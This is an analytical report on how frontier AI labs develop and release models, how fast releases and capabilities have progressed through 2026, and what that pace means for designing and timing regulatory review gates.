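# Frontier AI development cycles and the timing of regulation

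## Development cycles and regulatory gates: the basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The few companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as labs. In each development cycle, a lab develops a model, tests it, releases it, improves it for a while and then replaces it, and the replacement now tends to come within months or weeks. A government that wants a check on frontier models has to fit it into this cycle. It might require tests before a release, or a report once a training run passes a certain size. If the check takes longer than the lab needs to produce its next model, the result may be out of date by the time it arrives. The timing of regulation therefore depends on how labs build models and in what order.

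### From research idea to update

A cycle begins with research ideas from the lab's own staff and from published papers. The lab tries them on small models first, because experiments on large ones take more time and compute (the calculation needed to train, test or run a model). Together, the experiments use a lot of compute. The research group Epoch AI, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at roughly $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. These figures rely on press reports of company projections and include final training runs as well as experiments. Still, Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final training run but more in its development as a whole.

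Once the lab has chosen a design and has collected and cleaned its data, it starts pre-training, the first and largest training stage. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks for policymakers, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, the lab saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points.

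Post-training comes next and shapes the model's behaviour and skills. The lab may train the model further on chosen examples, or it may use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead. Labs typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so anyone who asks a lab for a model's test results has to say which checkpoint they mean.

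The lab then builds the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, are in the surrounding software, so a safety test of the model alone can give different results from a test of the whole system.

Internal use is the lab's own use of a model for work such as research and coding. It can start as soon as a checkpoint is useful, and the lab may never release the model. Outsiders know little about internal use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the main gaps in the public evidence. Before a release, a lab may let outside evaluators try the model for a limited period, called the test window. Some labs then give selected customers access before the public release. The lab usually publishes a system card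 (Google calls it a model card) with the public release, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Most frontier models stay on the lab's servers, but anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

After release, the lab watches how people use the model, fixes problems and trains it further. These updates keep the model current without repeating pre-training, and the gains from successive updates to the same base model can add up.

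This is the logical order, but in practice the stages overlap. Research is continuous, data work for one model can run alongside experiments for another, internal use can overlap with post-training, and a lab can pre-train a successor while still updating the model on sale. So there is often no single day when development ends and review could naturally begin.

### Generations and point releases

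A generation is a new model that comes from a new large training run or brings a comparable jump in capability. A point release is an improved version within a generation, usually made by further training an existing model. The difference matters to regulators because a new generation may have abilities that nobody has tested before, while a point release probably resembles its predecessor, so evaluators may still learn a good deal about it from earlier test results. However, further training can change a model more than the term "point release" suggests.

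Version numbers sometimes, but not always, distinguish a new generation (a whole number) from a point release (a decimal). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model, from November 2025, as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro as the new model's basis. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) places that model, from May 2026, in the Gemini 3 series, on the same foundation as the earlier Gemini 3 Flash, although its number might suggest a model midway to a new generation. The company's *Model cards* page lists fifteen cards with numbers starting with 3, counting image and audio versions, before Gemini 4 Argon appears in October 2026.

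OpenAI's numbering is misleading in a different way. A whole step in the GPT series used to mean about 100 times more training compute, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Until about September 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training so much more productive that a lab could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI guesses that this would have taken too long, given the pressure from rivals and Anthropic's lead in coding.

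GPT-5 was a new generation by capability, though not by the size of its training run. Epoch AI compared benchmark scores and found dramatic gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This is why the definition of a generation lets a model qualify by either criterion. Epoch AI also suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. If so, OpenAI chose the number after seeing how the model turned out.

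A plain statement of which model derives from which is a better guide than the number. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the open-weight Gemma 4 family, says that Gemma 4 does not derive from an earlier model and that later members of the family derive from Gemma 4. Such a statement establishes a model's ancestry, but only testing can show how much more the new model can do.

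### The four parts of a gate

A gate is a point that a model is not supposed to pass until someone has completed a check. The lab may be required to wait, may have agreed to wait, or may have been asked to. Every gate has a trigger that starts the check, evidence that the check requires, a review time, and a consequence if the model fails. The review time is the number of calendar days from the start of the check to the decision, including queueing and paperwork.

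A hypothetical law requires labs to give a government institute every new frontier model 30 days before public release, and forbids the release if testers find that the model would seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The trigger is the planned release, the evidence is the institute's test results, the review time is 30 days, and a failed model stays off the market until the lab has fixed it. Changing any one of these parts changes how the gate works. If the institute can only publish its findings, the lab can still release a failed model, though its reputation may suffer. If the institute has no deadline for its review, the law begins to resemble a moratorium.

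Choosing what should trigger a gate is hard. A gate at public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use. A compute threshold can catch a model earlier, but compute and capability do not always rise together. A rule that covered only models with more training compute than any before them would probably have missed GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 used more training compute. A trigger based on a capability result requires somebody to run the test first. Fixed dates avoid these problems but let a lab use a risky model for months until the next date. The worst trigger would apply to "new generations" and let the lab decide what counts as one.

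There is also a tradeoff between reviewing a model early and having good evidence about it. Before pre-training there is no model to test, so a reviewer can look only at plans, security arrangements and forecasts from smaller models. After post-training the reviewer can examine the model itself, but by then the lab has spent the money and has a strong incentive to seek quick approval. A lab can remove a model from its own servers after a bad result, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, so a review that could block an open-weight model has to happen before release.

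### Three clocks

People who complain that regulation is too slow for AI may have different delays in mind. The relevant periods are how long a lab takes to develop a model, how long reviewers take to examine it, and how long governments take to write the rules for those reviews.

The EU's AI Act shows how long it can take to write rules. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) recounts that the European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared during the negotiations, and in the final weeks of 2023 the negotiators were still fighting over whether and how to include frontier models. That is a long delay, but we can't infer from it how fast a European office could examine a model once the rules existed.

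Slow reviews and slow legislation also need different remedies. More testers, or earlier access for them, can speed up a review but not the passage of a law. A government can spend years on a law that then permits reviews within days. If a law fixes a technical detail, such as a compute threshold, reviewers may keep applying it quickly and faithfully after it has stopped identifying the models that matter.

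### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation", as Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, put it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The usual source is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert that grew out of the university's "Pacing Project". Marchant argues in his chapter that computing power, DNA sequencing and other technologies were improving exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower than in earlier decades. One of his examples is an American air pollution statute in which Congress tied requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep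 updating that standard. His remedies include faster rule-making, laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and rules that state principles and leave out the detail. Wallach and Marchant later wrote that without such changes, the usual methods will produce either no regulation of AI and robotics or bad regulation.

Not everyone accepts that the gap is a problem. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, points out that regulators sometimes lag on purpose, since a new technology may fail or change before anyone understands it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and argues that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". In his view, the general law of fraud, contract and compensation for harm already covers new technologies, and special statutes mostly entrench large firms and then become outdated. His point about outdated statutes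 is a good one, and Marchant would agree. But courts applying general law mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, which may be enough where money can repair the damage but is a poor answer to the kind of harm that a gate before release is meant to prevent.

*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), from the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, raises another objection, that talk of a pacing problem treats technology as an outside force acting on society. Labs choose their own speed, at least in part, as OpenAI did when it picked the quicker route to GPT-5. Emborg therefore says the gap can be narrowed by speeding up oversight or slowing development, and regrets that policymakers dismiss the second option so readily.

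### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, a government in 1908 could have altered the car's design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see them, so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. Faster law would not remove this difficulty, because a legislature that acted overnight in 1908 would still have had no evidence of the harms.

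Collingridge advised giving up on prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at low cost. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and someone who cannot foresee the harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. Croy also thought the dilemma too stark, because knowledge comes by degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. Many point releases resemble the electric car in this respect, since evaluators have already studied the parent model. A generation that brings a large jump in capability is closer to the car in 1908. Even then, a lab can keep correction easy, for example by offering the model only through its own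 servers, so that it can still restrict or withdraw the model when a harm comes to light.

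## How often frontier labs release new models

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, 1,020 days later, with only GPT-3.5 in between. In the first eleven months of 2026, it released six successive flagship models. Anyone who wants to fit a check between two releases needs to know how long the gap usually is, and that depends heavily on which models are counted.

### A dated list of releases

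The list below counts a release only if it put a newly named general-purpose model at the top of the lab's own range. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models, updates that kept an old name, and expensive "Pro" settings of a model already on sale. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI had two ranges, the GPT models and the "o" models trained to reason, and the top of either one counts. Models that a lab announced together count once. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also count once, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. The date is the first day customers could use the model, even as a preview or in a limited launch, except for GPT-3, where it is the date of the paper.

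| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (28 May) | | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (March) | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (5 Dec) | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
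| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
| 2026, to November | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) |

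Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give most of the dates for its models since August 2025, and Google's developer changelog (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the other dates, including OpenAI's up to July 2026, come from Epoch AI's list of models and scores. That list sometimes gives the date of a particular saved version, or of developer access, instead of the launch date. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, but the list has it in late January 2024. The table uses the launch date in such cases.

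These figures are the median number of days between releases, with the number of intervals in brackets. Each interval is counted in the year it ended, and the count starts with GPT-4 and the first Claude.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 (1) | 126 (2) | none |
| 2024 | 122 (3) | 106 (2) | 186 (2) |
| 2025 | 84 (5) | 75 (5) | 56 (3) |
| 2026, to November | 56 (6) | 70 (6) | 93 (3) |

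OpenAI's median gap between releases has more than halved since 2024, to 56 days in 2026. The 2026 figure is the same whichever day in November is used as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's median fell until 2025 and has hardly changed since. Google's figures vary widely because there are so few of them. One gap in 2026 lasted 236 days, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported in July that the model was still with test partners and that work on the next generation was under way.

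Frontier models are released so close together that the interval between them depends heavily on whether one uses the date of announcement or of availability. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers, companies and consumers on 10 November, 28 days after Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra raises a similar question, since the model went to selected customers before everyone else, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

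### Counting the cheaper models

A wider rule also includes smaller and cheaper general-purpose models. Under this rule, Anthropic had twelve releases in 2026 up to 9 November, and its median interval between releases falls from 70 days to about 23. Google's falls from 93 days to about 26, partly because of a run of Flash models (its fast, cheap line) and two more Gemini 4 models within a week. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a model for everyday tasks on 12 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed on 18 November with one for complex work at a lower price. For OpenAI's releases from January to July, the median falls from about 53 days to about 33 under the wider rule.

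Whether cheaper models are counted affects the trend in release intervals as well as their length. Anthropic's median interval fell from 65 days in 2025 to 23 in 2026 with cheaper models included, but only from 75 to 70 without them. So in 2026 Anthropic mostly sold more kinds of model, and replaced its best one about as often as before. In the autumn, it released three models from the same family, starting with Opus 5.5, followed by Sonnet 5.5 six days later and Haiku 5.5 nine days after that.

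The right rule depends on the purpose. A government worried about the most dangerous capability available would mainly watch the top models, while one that wants a safety report for every product needs the wider count. The strict rule can leave out a lab's most capable model, because a lab's cheaper line can overtake its expensive one. Gemini 3.7 Flash was clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Epoch AI's scores in August 2026, two months before Google released a new top model. A check that applied only to models sold as the flagship would not have covered Flash.

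Labs also release and retire cheap models faster. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days later. On 8 October, 56 days after releasing the older model, it retired that model and began automatically routing requests for it to the newer one. A company that had tested its product on Gemini 3.7 Flash was then running it on a different model.

### What other counts get wrong

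SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts six releases by Anthropic, five by OpenAI and four by Google in the four quarters to June 2026, or about one every 61, 73 and 91 days respectively. Its stated rule excludes point releases, but the count includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are point releases by most definitions.

The first two figures roughly match the table above, which lists six OpenAI releases in that period and seven from Anthropic, or six without Fable 5, which SwiftAlerts seems to have left out. The Google figure is less reliable. Google released only two new top models in those four quarters, and the count reaches four only if Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash are included. SwiftAlerts also describes Google as sprinting in the second quarter of 2026, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only new general-purpose Gemini model in that quarter.

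The gaps between releases are much shorter when the whole industry is counted together. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026. The average gap was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If this trend continued, a new frontier model would come out every day by about 2029, though Segreto warns against taking this projection at face value.

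Adding labs shortens the gap between releases even if no lab speeds up. Suppose one lab releases a model every 60 days. If two more labs start releasing at the same rate and the releases are evenly spaced, a new model comes out every 20 days. If the three labs instead release on days 0, 5 and 10 of each 60-day period, the gaps are 5, 5 and 50 days. The average gap is still 20 days, but the median is 5.

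The programmer Simon Willison recalls that the model most people considered best changed four times in November 2025, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and then Claude Opus 4.5. Yet OpenAI had taken 97 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Anthropic's new model came 56 days after its previous top model, and Google's came 238 days after its own.

Segreto's figures for single labs are less dramatic. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. These figures still show a steady acceleration in 2026 because Segreto also counts mid-range models. When only the top models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are pooled, the median gap is 70 days in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 27 in 2026 (without GPT-6.2 Astra). Both Segreto's count and the table above therefore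 show a large speed-up between 2024 and 2025, but whether it continued in 2026 depends on whether mid-range models are counted and how many labs are included.

The figure pooled across labs is still useful to a testing institute because it shows how often new models arrive for testing. The relevant figure for a law that makes one lab wait is the time between that lab's own releases.

### How much each release adds

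A model with a new name isn't necessarily better than the one before it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' scores on more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores below are Epoch AI's for successive top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as of September 2026.

| OpenAI | ECI | Change | Anthropic | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
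| GPT-5 | 150.0 | | Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | +3.7 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | +2.9 | Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | +0.3 | Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | +2.2 | Fable 5 | 162.5 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | +2.4 | | | |

Most of these scores are uncertain by about two points or more in either direction, so a small change in score may be noise. GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5. But when Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 without renaming it, the model's score rose 4.3 points, more than the gains of most renamed models in the table.

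Small improvements add up quickly. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's models gained 11 points in eleven months, almost half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. None of those six releases would count as a new generation on its own. A rule that required checks only for whole-number models would have covered GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but none of the models released between them.

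### Has progress itself accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI is improving faster, as release dates might suggest, using four measures of capability. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI); the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time; an index of mathematics tests; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked which best predicted the scores of the following six months.

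Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across them was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not trained for much. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

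More frequent releases can make progress appear to accelerate in this kind of test when it hasn't. If a lab's best internal model improves by one point every month and the lab releases a model once a year, the public's best model is on average six months behind the lab's. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average delay to half a month, so the public gains an extra 5.5 points during the switch even though research has not sped up. More releases also add data points to the recent period, giving it more weight in a fitted curve.

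To guard against this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- One version included only models that beat every earlier model when they came out.
- Another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- A daily version carried the best score so far forward until a new model beat it.
- The last drew a straight line between one record and the next, so that a long wait followed by a jump looks like gradual progress.

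The main conclusions held in all four. The fourth is the most relevant to release dates because it removes the steps that a change in release habits would alter. It can't show what labs had internally before a release, so a general change in how long they hold models back could still distort it.

Epoch AI's later update, with data up to August 2026, estimated that capability rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier models. The trend for reasoning models is linear, and Claude Fable 5, the last record in the series, was only half a point above it in June 2026. The growth rate therefore rose once, around September 2024, and then stayed roughly constant while several labs released models more and more often. In that period, shorter intervals between releases mostly meant smaller gains per release. At 14 points a year, a 120-day interval brings 4.6 points and a 60-day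 interval brings 2.3.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a more recent acceleration. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, partly from internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Its estimate of how much its trend had steepened depended on where the new period began. The slope rose from about 15.5 points a year to 28.8 with a break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with a break at Opus 4.6.

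The second figure would mean that Anthropic's rate of progress had more than quadrupled, but it covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. One unusually good model at the end of such a short period can produce almost any slope. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, or roughly five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was about one point above the trend, within the usual error, according to its system card.

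A five-month jump is large when top models last about ten weeks, but this was a jump within Anthropic's own series, and the rest of the industry had also advanced. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, in June, it scored less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from April. The evidence so far fits a one-off gain better than a lasting change in the speed of progress. Even so, a reviewer who had scheduled checks by the average rate of progress would have been unprepared for Mythos Preview.

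### How long a model stays on top

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the median top model now keeps its place for about seven weeks. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which recorded how long each model held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. None of the 17 leaders since has lasted 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest with 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84.

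A recount from Epoch AI's September data gives a median lead of 48 days, so the seven-week figure is about right. But the headline comparison with GPT-4 overstates how much leads have shortened since then, because GPT-4's year at the top was an outlier. Models that took the lead in 2024 held it for a median of 62 days, compared with 55 days for those in 2025 and 47 days for the first three in 2026.

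Any model that beats the top score counts as the new leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it required a statistically significant difference. It also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, which can change which model was ahead. In the data used for the seven-week figure, GPT-5.5 Pro still led in June 2026, with 161.3 points to Fable 5's 161.0. By September, the recalculated scores were 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which put Fable 5 in the lead from the day of its release. It kept the lead until at least mid-August, although Anthropic suspended access to it for almost three weeks during that time.

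Most users keep using a model after a more capable one is released, and any dangerous abilities it had remain. But about half the time, a seven-week review that began on a model's release day would end after a more capable model had become available.

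## What determines the length of a development cycle

OpenAI and Anthropic now replace their top models about every two months, yet the largest training runs of known length took about three months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Labs also need time for research before a run and for post-training and testing after it, so they can't be going through a whole cycle for every release. Some of the speed comes from reusing models and overlapping projects, and some may come from AI that does part of the research.

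### The longest sensible training run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why it would be a mistake for a lab to keep training one model for years. A rival that started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it.

In their basic model, a lab has a fixed budget and must finish by a date T. It buys its chips at time S, starts training at once and keeps the same chips to the end. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g per year. If the lab waits, it gets faster chips but has less time to use them. The compute it gets per dollar is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time left:

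F(S) = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the speed that a dollar buys at time zero. The best starting date is where the derivative with respect to S is zero:

H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The first factor is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which makes the best run length, T − S, equal to 1/g. If the run is longer than that, the lab gains by starting a day later, because it loses only a small part of the run and the better chips speed up all the remaining days. If the run is shorter, the lab loses more from the delay than it gains from the better chips.

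The length of a development cycle depends on what the lab gains by waiting. Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years for hardware performance per dollar, which gives an annual growth rate of g = ln 2 ÷ 2.46 = 0.281. The compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months because budgets were growing as well, so its g was about 1.31. Better algorithms added another 0.54.

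| What the lab gains by waiting | g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 0.281 | 43 months |
| Better chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 15 months |
| Better chips and a bigger budget | 1.31 | 9 months |
| All three | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the lab has to buy all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, the limit for chips and budgets goes back to 43 months. Better algorithms are still a reason to wait, because a lab more or less fixes its training method when the run begins. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which algorithms improve and the lab can add chips during the run, and got a limit of 10.2 months.

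In July 2025, Epoch AI updated the calculation, using progress in hardware and algorithms but leaving out budgets because labs can now add chips mid-run. It estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. These rates give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Algorithms account for most of g, and their rate of improvement is also the least certain number. The limit would be 12 months if algorithms improved only twofold a year, and less than six months if they improved sixfold.

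When a lab trains for less than the ideal time, its compute falls by a smaller proportion than its training time. With g at 1.31, a six-month run gets about 92% of the compute of the ideal nine-month run by the same deadline, and a three-month run gets 64%.

### What labs actually do

The longest language-model training run on Epoch AI's list took 180 days and produced Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

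The largest runs don't show this growth clearly. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its training run took five days less. xAI got the extra compute by using more and better chips.

There is also good evidence that labs don't plan their runs as the model assumes. Across 95 past training runs, the average chip was about two and a half years out of date, and the best available hardware would have given roughly twice the performance per dollar. If labs were trading time against hardware, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse chips, but there was almost no sign of this. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they don't plan around future chips because progress is too hard to predict.

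Two of the model's assumptions help explain the mismatch. Chips improve in jumps every year or two, not steadily as the model assumes, so a lab that delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. A lab can also reuse its chips after the run, but the model assumes that it must recover their whole cost from one AI system.

Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the limit can hold even if labs don't calculate the best length, because labs that train for much longer or shorter will fall behind. This is a reasonable defence of 1/g as an upper limit, but it doesn't show that the formula describes how labs decide. Epoch AI has since accepted that labs mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and customers they would lose by releasing it late. This would explain why labs stop at about three months when the formula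 allows eight or nine.

### How releases outpace training runs

The simplest way to release a new model quickly is to train an old one further, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI probably made its first reasoning model, o1, the same way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o, and OpenAI released o1-preview 122 days after GPT-4o. If the assumption is right, OpenAI used one pre-training run for both an ordinary chatbot and a new kind of model that was much better at mathematics and programming.

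Post-training also gives a lab more freedom to choose release dates. A pre-training run has a planned end, and a half-trained model is usually not worth selling. Post-training produces a series of checkpoints, and the lab can release one whenever it improves enough on the previous release.

A lab can also run several cycles at once. Suppose each cycle takes twelve months from first experiments to release, and the lab starts a new one every two months. It then has six projects under way and can release a model every two months, although each project still takes twelve months. Google overlapped cycles in this way when it started on Gemini 4 before it had finished with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Overlap costs money because every project needs staff and compute.

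Labs often make cheaper models by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

A lab can produce a whole range of models soon after finishing one large one by training smaller models on its outputs, which is called distillation. In a well-documented case, R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. After training on R1's outputs, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough for this kind of training, far fewer than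 a pre-training run uses. Distilled models tend to do worse at recalling facts, though, and their developers may have tuned them to particular benchmarks.

### Where the compute goes

Most of a lab's compute spending goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the lab has to test it at several sizes before it risks a full run. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs that can learn from their rivals' models, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

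Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and development compute at $4.1 billion, against $2.7 billion for running models for customers. Like OpenAI's figures, these come from press reports, and the $4.1 billion covers both experiments and final training runs.

If a lab uses most of its compute on experiments to decide what to train, it can shorten its development cycle more by speeding up those experiments than by shortening the final training run. More chips help because the lab can run more experiments in parallel, but they help less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one.

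The split also limits what a regulator can see by watching only the largest training runs. By the time such a run starts, the lab has already done much of the research that determines what the model will be able to do.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

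*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model-development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Epoch AI designed the rating scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

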